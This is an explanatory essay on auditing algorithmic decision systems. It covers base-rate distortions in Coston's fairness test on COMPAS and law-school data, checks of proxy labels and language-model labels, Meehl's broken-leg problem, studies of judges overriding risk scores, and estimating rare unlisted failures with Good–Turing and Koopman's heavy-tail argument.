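In the test on race (being Black), the p-value was 0.0255 and the threshold was 0.025, so COMPAS narrowly failed. The threshold was that low only because there were two tests. If Coston had tested race alone, it would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed. The paper's appendix lists the same comparison as a clear pass, with a p-value near zero, and does not explain the difference.

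The race result is therefore weak evidence either way. The data also cover only released defendants, although courts use such scores on all defendants.

The p-values near 1 in this one-sided test are strong evidence of the opposite result, that losses are lower for race than for grades. A good score with too little data would usually give a middling p-value instead, so more data of the same kind would not change this result. It is still unclear whether a lower loss means that the model predicts race better.

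### Lopsided outcomes

Some outcomes are easy to predict without information about individuals. About 93% of the students in the law-school data are white, so assigning every student a 93% chance of being white would give a low average loss without using any grades. The calculation below, which is not in Coston's paper, suggests that this base-rate effect matters a great deal.

If we replace the model's scores with random numbers, which don't predict the outcome, recalibration gives everyone the same probability: the overall share q of people who have the outcome. The average log loss is then −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

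| Share of people with the outcome | Average log loss of a useless score |
|---|---|
| 50%, such as above-median grades | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 8% | 0.28 |
| 93%, such as being white in the law-school data | 0.25 |

Random numbers would therefore have a loss 0.44 lower for race than for above-median grades. Coston reports a gap of 0.50 for the real model. With squared error, random numbers give a gap of about 0.185, and the reported gap is 0.19.

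The 91% figure has the same problem. If random numbers replaced the model's scores, each white student's loss for race would be −ln 0.93, or 0.07. That is lower than the loss for any other outcome, provided that fewer than 93% of students passed the bar, as the paper's figures imply. Race would then be the best-predicted outcome for every white student, or 93% of cases. Scores containing no information about the students would therefore produce a slightly higher figure than the real model did.

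Coston argues that recalibrating for each outcome removes artefacts of base rates (how common each outcome is overall). It does remove one such artefact. Before recalibration, scores close to 0.5 look like terrible predictions of race even if they separate white from non-white students well, and both the ordinary model and the one trained to hide race passed the test. But even after recalibration, an outcome that occurs in 93% of cases is easier to guess than one that occurs in half of them.

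One result in the appendices supports the objection, and nothing in them resolves it. Coston repeated the test with high family income as the impermissible outcome. About 8% of applicants had a high family income, and the model could hardly detect it, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.65 for overall grades. The model still failed the test with a p-value of about 1, and its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, which is also the share of applicants who did not have a high income. Another appendix compares first-year grades with overall grades, and the model fails as it should, but both outcomes split the students about evenly, so this check can't reveal the problem.

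The distortion can also produce a false pass. If 95% of students have the permissible outcome and 50% have the impermissible one, a system that outputs random numbers will have a loss of 0.20 on the first and 0.69 on the second, and will pass easily given enough cases.

The age result for COMPAS is doubtful for the same reason. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, gives re-arrest rates by race for a filtered version of the COMPAS data, which imply an overall rate of 47%. A much smaller share of defendants were under 25, only 33% even among the tenth with the highest scores. If 20% of all defendants were under 25, the difference in base rates alone would produce a gap of about 0.19, more than the 0.14 that Coston reports.

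A fairer comparison would measure how much each score improves on guessing the base rate. Coston's tables allow a rough version of this for the law-school data. The model reduced the squared error for first-year grades by 5%, from 0.25 to 0.2375. For race, a nearly identical model in the appendix reduced it by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on whether 93% or 94% of the students were white (the paper gives both figures). AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, was also higher for race (0.89) than for first-year grades (0.63).

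The concern about race is probably still valid, although the published test exaggerates the evidence for it. The dataset is also missing some students, particularly non-white ones. The reported failure for family income probably isn't valid. COMPAS predicted being under 25 almost as well as it predicted re-arrest (AUC 0.69 versus 0.70), which is still troubling for a tool that courts use to judge risk. This test should use outcomes with similar base rates or compare improvements over the base rate.

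### Independent measures and the ideal target

Passing the test has limited value if the permissible outcome is itself a poor measure of the construct. COMPAS could predict re-arrest far better than it predicts age and still predict crime poorly. A tester therefore also has to check whether the score agrees with several measures of the construct, which psychologists call convergent validity.

The measures need separate sources of error. The city could compare its scores with nurses' assessments at home, pharmacy records of uncollected prescriptions, and a survey about who has trouble washing and dressing. If the scores agree with hospital bills but with none of these, they probably reflect hospital use more than need. Adding ambulance calls and outpatient bills would not help much, because those records miss the same people as hospital admissions.

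An older method, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, makes this more systematic. Researchers measure two qualities, such as illness and wealth, using the same two methods, such as a survey and official records. Illness in the survey should correlate more strongly with illness in the records than with wealth in the survey. If it doesn't, the measurements depend more on the method than on the quality. Coston didn't use this approach because a tester often has only one measure of the impermissible outcome.

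The comparison should also cover each group separately, since an average can hide an error that affects one group. The health-cost study found the problem this way.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turned that experience into a four-step procedure for organisations. It starts with a list of every algorithm in use. For each one, staff write down its ideal target, which is what it ought to predict, and its actual target, which is what it does predict. In the health-cost case, as Brookings explains, these were illness and cost. TechTarget describes a screening table with columns for the algorithm, the two targets and the risk of bias. Filled in for three systems, it might look like this:

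| System | Ideal target | Actual target | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits | Serious illness that visits would prevent | Emergency admission | Misses people who fall ill at home and never call an ambulance |
| Welfare checks | Deliberate fraud | Any inaccuracy in a claim | Flags people who make honest mistakes on complicated forms |
| Hiring | Doing the job well | Past hiring decisions | Rejects the kinds of people whom past recruiters rejected |

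A few people who know the work could complete this in an afternoon, without any data. Measuring the problem takes longer. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, a set of slides on the playbook, recommends documenting how well each algorithm predicts the ideal target, overall and for each group. That requires a measure of the ideal target, which will have its own errors.

According to the slides, organisations commonly found that nobody knew which algorithms they were using. The slides also say that the team found bias almost everywhere it looked, and that retraining on a better target could fix nearly all of it. This is the team's own account of the organisations it worked with, so it doesn't show how common such bias is elsewhere.

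### Choosing between candidate labels

A team with several possible labels can compare them before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called AEquity, which checks whether a label selects similar kinds of patients in different groups.

AEquity uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses each patient's record into a short summary and tries to rebuild the record from it. The software trains the autoencoder on increasingly large samples and tracks how quickly its errors fall. It uses this curve to estimate, for each group, how many patients the model needs to learn the pattern. If the estimates for Black and White patients with the same label differ a lot, the label may mean different things in the two groups. The team then chooses the label with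 the smallest difference.

Gulamali and colleagues applied this to health-cost data from 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. Among patients at high risk of large total costs, the groups' values differed by 0.47. The scale is log base 2, so one group would need about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. Among patients at high risk of having many active chronic conditions, the groups did not differ significantly. The results therefore favored predicting chronic conditions over costs, as the earlier study's had, using 3% of the available data.

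That is useful for a team that lacks the resources to train and test a model for every label. But the researchers already knew the answer in this case, and the confidence interval for chronic conditions ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so a small difference is possible. More fundamentally, a label can be wrong even when groups look similar. If a label ignores depression in everybody, Black and White patients with that label may look alike, but depressed patients in both groups will still be overlooked.

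### Reading a sample by hand

Someone can also read the cases and judge them. This costs much more than computing a score, so institutions are tempted to use a language model instead. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a language model's judgments can't reliably identify the best of several options when the model's bias may differ between them.

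The proof resembles the example of the two cities. Suppose the city is choosing between two programs that summarise letters from residents, and a language model gives program A an average mark of 0.80 and program B 0.75. The marks may be right, or the model may overrate A by 0.10 because A's summaries are long, in which case A deserves 0.70 and B is better. The city would see the same marks in both situations, so any rule based only on the marks must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Collecting more marks from the model would make the city more confident without showing which situation it is in.

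The result holds only if the bias can take any form. If the language model overrated every program by the same amount, its ranking would be correct. But the city can't know whether the bias is uniform without having people check some of the summaries.

The choice of which summaries to check can also distort the measured success rate. Suppose the language model has low confidence in 20 of 100 summaries. Of those 20, 10 are good, and of the other 80, 76 are good, so the program's real success rate is 86%. A reviewer reads all 20 low-confidence summaries and a random 8 of the other 80. On average, 7.6 of those 8 are good. If she averages everything she read without weighting it, she gets 17.6 out of 28, or 63%. Reading more summaries in the same proportions would not correct this error.

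She can repair the estimate if she chose at random and recorded the probabilities. Each summary from the larger group had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so it counts ten times. This gives 10 + 76 good summaries out of 100, the correct 86%. Ao and colleagues apply the same weights to the difference between the human's mark and the language model's, then add the result to the language model's average:

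estimate = average of F + average of (A/π) × (Y − F)

Here F is the language model's mark, Y is the human's, A is 1 if a human checked the case and 0 if not, and π is the probability of a check. Every case needs some chance of a check, even if it looks easy, because no formula can recover the errors in easy cases if nobody ever checks them.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, Ao and colleagues report that their method found the best model in all 40 trials of a customer-support ticket-sorting task, while cutting the cost of human checks by 90%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and the method assumes the human verdicts are correct.

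### A precise label and a wrong estimate

A common way to check a language model's labels is to read some of the cases it flagged and calculate the share that are right, which is called the label's precision. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how badly this check can mislead. Farahat used a language model to label which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work, then used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay than similar on-site jobs.

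About 95% of the postings that the model marked as remote were remote according to their text. Yet the uncorrected estimate of the pay gap was 0.086 on a logarithmic scale (about 9%), nearly 40% below the corrected estimate of 0.14 (about 15%).

Employers fill in a field that records whether a job is remote, and the model failed to mark 55% of the jobs recorded there as remote. It usually caught short postings that mentioned remote work at the top, and often missed long ones that mentioned it once further down. Longer postings tended to be for better-paid jobs, and within groups of similar jobs, the remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. Each miss distorted both sides of the comparison, because it moved a remote job into the non-remote group.

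To see which errors mattered, Farahat corrected them one kind at a time, treating the employers' field as the truth. The correct value was 0.150, and the model's errors had lowered the estimate to 0.086. Removing the false alarms made the estimate slightly worse, at 0.077, while removing the misses brought it to 0.153. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but spread them at random among the remote jobs, the estimate was 0.128. About two thirds of the error therefore came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed.

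The employers' field also contained errors. Of the postings that the model seemed to have marked wrongly, 86% were remote according to their own text. A tester who assumed the field was always correct would have counted the employers' mistakes as model errors.

This evidence comes from one dataset and one fairly small language model, and Farahat shows that false alarms can matter more under other conditions. Nobody can tell which error dominates without reading some unflagged cases. Suppose the city used a language model to find letters that mention the loss of a carer. A clerk could read 200 flagged letters, confirm 190 of them, and never learn that the model had missed half the residents who wrote about one.

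Reading unflagged cases takes patience because most are correct. In the LinkedIn data, a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses. Farahat recommends a small pilot that reads both flagged and unflagged cases, then a second round of reading where the pilot suggests the errors are.

People checking the labels should not see the outcome being analysed. The relationship between pay and a person's judgements of which jobs were remote was about three times as steep when the person could see the salary as when they could not, though Farahat calls this difference suggestive but not conclusive. A nurse checking the city's labels should likewise read each file without knowing the resident's score or whether the hospital later admitted them.

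### Which check for which failure

Most of these checks work on averages or samples, so they can miss a fault that affects only a handful of people.

| Check | Data it needs | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cases kept out of training | Past cases with labels | Poor prediction of the target | A target that differs from the purpose |
| Comparing losses on permissible and impermissible outcomes | Scores and at least two yes-or-no outcomes for the same people | A score that predicts a named impermissible outcome as well as the intended one | Outcomes nobody named, a poor permissible outcome, and distortion from unequal base rates |
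| Comparing scores with independent measures | Several measures of the construct from separate sources, with group membership | A score that reproduces the errors of one source | Errors that all the measures share |
| Writing the ideal target beside the actual target | A clear purpose and people who know the work | An obvious mismatch, before anyone builds the system | The size of the mismatch, and any mismatch those people don't recognise |
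| AEquity | Candidate labels, group membership and a small balanced sample | A label that selects different kinds of people in different groups | A label that is wrong in the same way for every group |
| Reading a random sample by hand | Full case files, readers who can't see the outcome, and recorded selection probabilities | Systematic errors, including misses among unflagged cases | Facts absent from the files, and mistakes the readers share |
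| Changing one fact | Permission to run the system on invented cases | A relevant fact that has no effect, or the wrong one | Facts that nobody thinks to change |

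## Why unusual cases hardly affect average scores

In Paul Meehl's example of a broken-leg case, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. An actuarial table, which records how often something has happened in the past, therefore gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that would put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90% because it doesn't include whether his leg is broken.

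In a 1954 book that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, Meehl accepted that people could notice unusual facts, such as a broken leg. He still concluded that, for a broad class of predictions, a formula would do at least as well as a clinician. These views are compatible because he judged clinicians and formulas by their average scores over many cases, and one unusual case hardly affects an average.

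### How the average splits into groups

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, derives Meehl's conclusion from the terms of the contest. The question has only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. The clinician and the formula have the same machine-readable data, and the better average score wins. The argument then takes three steps:

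1. People with the same recorded features must get the same prediction, since nothing in the data separates them. Call this prediction p.
2. The average score therefore splits by group. Suppose n of the N people share a set of features, and a share q of them have the outcome. Their group adds (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)] to the average, where S is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome turns out to be 1 or 0.
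3. Changing one group's prediction doesn't affect what any other group adds, so a forecaster can choose the best prediction for each group separately. The only fact about the group inside the square brackets is its outcome rate, q. The best prediction therefore depends on that rate and the penalty formula. With squared error, the bracket equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q.

A clinician who follows these rules can at best match the outcome rates. But the derivation uses rates that nobody knows until the outcomes are in. A real table estimates them from past cases, and those estimates can be wrong if a group is small or the population has changed. The algebra explains why formulas have an advantage, but experiments are needed to find out how often they predict better than clinicians.

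### The cost of one obvious mistake

Suppose Glotz has a broken leg on 1 Friday in 1,000. On an ordinary Friday, a prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if he goes and 0.81 if he stays at home. He goes nine times in ten, so the average error is 0.09. When his leg is broken, he certainly stays at home, so the error is 0.81.

| Method | Error on an ordinary Friday | Error with a broken leg | Average over all Fridays |
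|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.0907 |
| Predict 0 if his leg is broken | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0899 |

Knowing about the leg improves the average by about 0.0008, or less than 1%. Over 1,000 Fridays, chance variation in the professor's ordinary habits typically shifts the average by about 0.0076, more than nine times as much. If a tester scored the two methods in separate periods, each period would have to last about 88,000 Fridays, or nearly 1,700 years, for that variation to shrink to the size of the improvement.

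Scoring both methods on the same Fridays removes most of the luck from the comparison, because their forecasts differ only when his leg is broken. But the tester then needs a second forecaster who knows about the leg, and has to look at the one day when the forecasts disagree.

Switching to log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, doesn't help much. The broken leg adds about 0.0023 to an average of about 0.325, again less than 1%.

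In the invented city, one resident's squared error is at most 1, so a mistake about any one of the 50,000 residents can raise the average by at most 0.00002. The same limit applies to the diabetic widower, whether he lives or dies.

Facts that are individually rare can be common together. Suppose 50 mishaps each keep Glotz at home on 1 Friday in 1,000, and no two coincide. Together they affect 5% of Fridays and add about 0.04 to the average error. A tester would notice such a large increase but might conclude that Glotz is hard to predict, because the average alone doesn't show whether the professor is moody or injured.

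### Formulas against people

The earliest contest Meehl found took place in Illinois in the 1920s. As Recht recounts, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men seeking parole on 21 factors, such as whether they had ever held a job, with one point for each factor in a man's favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

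Burgess compared his formula with the judgement of two prison psychiatrists, using records of 1,000 men. When predicting that a man would succeed on parole, the formula was correct 86% of the time, and the psychiatrists 85% and 80%. When predicting that a man would violate parole, the formula was correct 51% of the time, and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula made a prediction for every man. Burgess hoped the formula would make the parole system more liberal and less political.

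Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons in 2000, counting as mechanical any method that a person could write down as explicit steps. The mechanical method was more accurate by at least about 5 percentage points in 46% of them. The two were within about 5 points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in under 6%. When the mechanical method was better, the margin was also wide more often than when clinicians were better. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar pattern in 48 comparisons in 2006.

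Newer evidence from medicine is less favorable to formulas. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that compared how well doctors and statistical models predict patients' outcomes. Most of the comparisons measured discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't.

| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | Little or no difference | People better |
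|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues | 124 | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Grove and colleagues went by the size of the difference, while the medical review counted statistically significant differences in discrimination. Only four of the review's studies compared calibration, and the models did better on it. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 30 in 100 patients given a 30% chance of the outcome go on to have it.

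*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found that rules were rarely better than doctors at diagnosis. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and ruled out the disease in more people than doctors did. The choice between a doctor and a rule therefore depended on how bad each kind of error was.

One possible explanation is that the doctors in these studies had examined the patients and knew things the formula did not, which Meehl's contest doesn't allow. Either way, Recht's claim that statistical prediction is "never worse" seems too strong for medicine. But the older reviews still make it hard to assume that an experienced professional will beat a simple formula when both have the same facts.

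### Claims to have spotted an exception

Many clinicians disliked the idea of treating a patient as a member of a group. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that, even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of doing so, because his future depends on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued against this kind of objection that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from their earlier patients either.

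Meehl ended up closer to Hill. He agreed that cases are unique and that a clinician may notice something a formula can't. But a clinician who says "this one is different" has made a prediction, and we can count how often such predictions come true. Meehl thought that if they come true less often than the table's, we should ignore the clinician, however sure he feels.

Suppose a friend of the professor sometimes announces that something has happened and changes his Friday forecast from 0.9 to 0. If she is right, the change reduces the squared error by 0.81. If she is wrong and it is an ordinary Friday, the change increases the expected squared error by the same amount, from 0.09 to 0.9. Her changes therefore improve the average only if she is right more than half the time.

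Suppose she is right one time in four. On the Fridays when she speaks up, ignoring her gives an average error of 0.27, and obeying her gives 0.675. Her warnings still contain information, because Glotz goes to the cinema on only 67.5% of those Fridays. A forecaster who treats her warning as one more feature and predicts 0.675 has an average error of 0.219, which is better than either ignoring or obeying her.

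Later work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues suggests that many experts resemble this friend. CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses research papers, quotes them as writing that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". The broken leg is persuasive partly because it is so clear, and a vague feeling that a defendant seems sincere is a much weaker reason to overrule a table.

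### Whether average scoring is fair

Recht accepts most of the evidence but calls the contest between clinicians and formulas rigged, because once everybody agrees to judge predictions by their average score, that choice determines the best method. He calls this "metrical determinism". Formulas suit multiple-choice questions, such as whether a man will go into hospital within a year, but the contest leaves out everything else a clinician does. Meehl never proposed to do away with clinicians, and he thought them indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what the man needs now that his wife has died.

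A clinician with better information can still achieve a better average score than an automated system, and some do. But average scoring treats numerical errors of the same size as equally bad, even if one causes a minor inconvenience and the other a death. An institution can change this by weighting cases according to harm, provided its objective includes that harm.

The potential harm also changes how often a person who claims an exception has to be right. Suppose a nurse can telephone a resident for $50, and the council values an avoided emergency at $20,000. Telephoning everybody whom a neighbour worries about pays for itself if at least one call in 400 prevents an emergency. The cinema example has a 50% requirement because the friend's claim replaces the forecast. The requirement is much lower for a person who can only ask for a further check.

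Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that a decision maker should not presume that a rule fits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before applying the rule, the decision maker should take care to rule out that the person is an exception, with more care where the decision could do more harm. If the harm would be severe, the decision maker should presume that the person is an exception until confident enough that they are not.

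Anyone defending a right of this kind must explain why software deserves more suspicion than an official with a rulebook, since both rely on generalisations. Cen and Raghavan point to scale. One recruiter may wrongly reject a good applicant whom the next recruiter hires, but a program used by many employers may reject her at all of them. The program's mistakes are also harder to anticipate, because small changes to the training data sometimes produce a very different rule with different exceptions.

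A rule can also fail people who are not unusual. Cen and Raghavan point out that, besides scarce training data and missing facts, errors can arise because a model is too simple, as when it fits a straight line to a curve, or because it is used in a different place or time from the one its data describe.

To judge whether a decision respects the right, they would consider how individualised the rule is, how uncertain it is, and how much harm the decision could do. They compare this with *Woodson v. North Carolina*, a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling that requires a court to consider an offender's character, record and circumstances before imposing a death sentence. A person claiming the right would not have to prove that the rule had made a mistake, and would not be guaranteed a favourable decision.

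The proposal is most convincing when the institution can give someone the benefit of the doubt without taking anything from anyone else. It is harder to apply to the city's 500 places. If a nurse visits one resident as an exception, another resident goes without, and that person may be an exception too. It also doesn't tell the decision maker how to recognise an exception. Cen and Raghavan acknowledge that anyone who could identify all of them in advance could simply correct the rule. The right can therefore make somebody look at the case, but Meehl's question of whether looking improves the decision remains. (Some laws already give people a right to human review, which raises the same question.)

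### Decisions that no simple rule explains

Courtrooms are a good place to look for broken-leg cases, because judges hear things there that never reach a database. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates granted a personal bond, which releases a person without payment, in 17.5% of cases and required a secured bond with a cash amount in the rest.

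The team used the court data to look for decision trees that would reproduce each magistrate's decisions. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the defendant under 25?" Several trees often fit the same magistrate about equally well, so the team collected all the good ones and looked for cases that all of them got wrong. These "unexplainable" cases made up about 18% of the total, ranging from 2% to 33% for individual magistrates.

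The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 of these cases. All of them fell into three categories:

- **Form errors:** on one form, someone had ticked more than one type of bond, and the magistrate's comments contradicted the decision in the dataset.
- **Information from outside the county:** one defendant had missed court because, he said, he was in custody elsewhere. The magistrate took this into account, but the county's data did not include it.
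- **Details of the case:** two men faced the same type of charge, assault on a family member, and had similar records. The magistrate granted only one a personal bond because of how violent the other assault was.

The man who missed court because he was in custody elsewhere is close to a pure broken-leg case. A missed court date normally suggests that someone may miss another, but his reason removes most of that suspicion. The form errors show, however, that an apparent exception may only be a clerk's mistake.

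The finding would be stronger with a comparison group, because files in which the trees matched the decision may also contain violent details and news from other counties. A magistrate's written reasons may not be the real reasons for the decision. The study also lacks data on what defendants did after release, so it can't show whether the unusual decisions were good.

After Manchanda and colleagues removed the cases that simple trees couldn't explain, small decision trees could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. Removing those cases first makes the result partly circular. A rule that always refused a personal bond would also have matched 82.5% of the original decisions. However, some of the trees did well on both grants and refusals. The tree for Judge 4 had a balanced accuracy, which gives grants and refusals equal weight, of about 93%.

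When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models for Judge 9 and Judge 4 gave different results 94% of the time. So although many departures from a rule reflect facts about the defendant, which rule applies depends heavily on which magistrate hears the case.

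### What happens when people override a score

Researchers can tell whether overrides help only if they know what happened afterwards. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses such outcomes to evaluate overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and could ignore both.

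The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge releases more risky people and so sees more misconduct. Misconduct meant missing court or getting arrested for a new crime. If a judge released 70% of defendants, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores. To estimate outcomes for people a judge had detained, they relied, as the New York bail study had, on courts assigning cases more or less at random.

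On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, which makes it less likely that judges were pursuing a different legal aim. However, the results come from one city and depend on estimates of how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

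The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar demographics, politics and experience, although far fewer of the successful judges had worked in law enforcement. The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have.

To test this, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a model that predicted the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts, as the New York researchers had done. The less successful judges did worse than the model, like the judges in New York. The successful judges did better than the model, so some of what they noticed beyond the recorded facts improved their decisions.

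In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to impose cash bail, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is not a very good predictor of misconduct. They tended to detain more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These extra detentions made no detectable difference to misconduct.

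Angelova and colleagues describe mixed results from other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees. Most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification in how patients responded. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

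People also override a system for reasons unrelated to the case. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, while misconduct changed little. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who released someone against advice might expect more blame if the release went wrong.

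An institution also cannot rely on its staff to notice that the system itself has changed. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool for immigration detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. The paper reports that the tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override that recommendation. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule the officers who did favour release.

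### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

A useful override normally relies on a specific fact that the system did not have and that bears on the outcome it predicts. For example, a judge might learn that a defendant missed court because he was in jail in another county. If the score already includes missed court dates, a judge who overrides it because the defendant has missed court before is counting the same fact twice. An unrelated crime in yesterday's hearing is also a poor reason for an override, since it is not a fact about this defendant.

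The person who overrides the system should write down the fact that prompted the override before knowing the outcome. Otherwise, people can easily remember the overrides that turned out to be right and forget the rest. Writing down the reason also lets somebody check it, for instance by calling the other county's jail.

Scoring each person's overrides, as Meehl wanted, requires many cases. Suppose 20% of the defendants a judge releases against the algorithm's advice commit misconduct. Over 100 such releases, chance alone would typically shift her rate by 4 percentage points in either direction, which could hide a real difference between her judgment and the algorithm's. A court would do better to pool all its judges' overrides and group them by reason. With 2,500 releases for the same reason, chance would typically shift the rate by less than 1 point.

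Even then, the court can score only releases against advice, not detentions, because it can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). A judge who is too strict will have few visible mistakes, so a court that counts only those will push its judges towards detention.

When a reason turns out to be reliable and fairly common, the institution can add it to the data. *Man vs Model of Man*, a psychology paper from 1970, argued that where good outcome data exist, people should work on finding new cues for the formula. If the city's nurses log 40 residents a year whose carers have died, the register should probably have a field for a carer's death. A reason that comes up once in ten years will never have a reliable success rate, so the city still needs someone to answer the phone for those cases.

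## Testing a system on rare and unlisted cases

The city's nurses have seen residents lose their carers, so the city can add a field for this to the register, write test cases about it and check what the system does. Other events may be just as rare, but nobody at the city has thought of them, so no field, rule or test covers them. A tester can find some of these unlisted cases and list them. For the rest, she can estimate how common they are and check whether the system requests help when one comes up.

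### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the city picks 3,000 past cases at random, nurses judge each one by hand, and they find no bad decisions. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the city can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Because −ln 0.05 is about 3, the upper limit on p is close to 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 cases.

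So 3,000 clean cases rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. A rate just below that would still mean almost 50 bad decisions among 50,000 residents. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, nurses would have to judge 30,000 cases and find no failures.

The limit applies to the average over all cases. If only 30 of the 3,000 residents had recently lost a carer, and the system handled all 30 well, it could still fail about 10% of such people. If a type of case occurs once in 10,000, the chance that the sample misses it is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, although the city has about five such residents.

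The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the cases the system will handle, and that the nurses recognise every failure. If they miss half the failures, the limit doubles to 1 in 500. The limit covers only failures that a reader can see in the file, however large the sample is, so it excludes the one in the diabetic widower's case.

### Estimating what the sample missed

The sample also gives some information about what is missing from it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to use this information while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

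Suppose a nurse sorts the 3,000 cases into types, and 12 of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new type is 12/3,000, or 0.4%. If one case is removed from the sample at random, there is a 12/3,000 chance that none of the other 2,999 cases is of its type. The next case to arrive is in much the same position as the removed case, so its chance of being a new type is about the same.

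For the whole city, 0.4% is 200 residents. The system handled all 12 one-off cases correctly, which is mildly reassuring, but 12 cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of 22% on new types.

The estimate assumes that cases arrive independently and that the mix of cases stays the same. If a care home closes and ten of its residents appear in the sample, one unexpected event produces ten cases of the same type, so that type isn't counted among those seen only once. A new benefit rule or an epidemic can change the mix suddenly.

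The result also depends on what the nurse counts as a type. If she files the widower under "diabetes", he isn't a new type. If she treats every resident's life as unique, all 3,000 types appear once and the estimate is 100%. She could reasonably group cases that call for the same decision for the same reason. Even then, the estimate doesn't measure how much harm new types could do or how many there are, since the 200 residents could belong to two new types or to 200.

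### The long tail

Self-driving car engineers have thought about this problem for years, because cars meet strange situations at speed. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often the car meets any one kind | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
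| Kinds it meets during testing | All of them, about ten times each | About 1% of them |
| Miles between surprises once engineers have fixed what they found | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 repairs make the car only 1% safer. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, concludes that a distribution like this could make it impossible to get autonomous vehicles (AVs) acceptably safe by test-driving them and fixing each failure. The cars would also need to detect unexpected situations.

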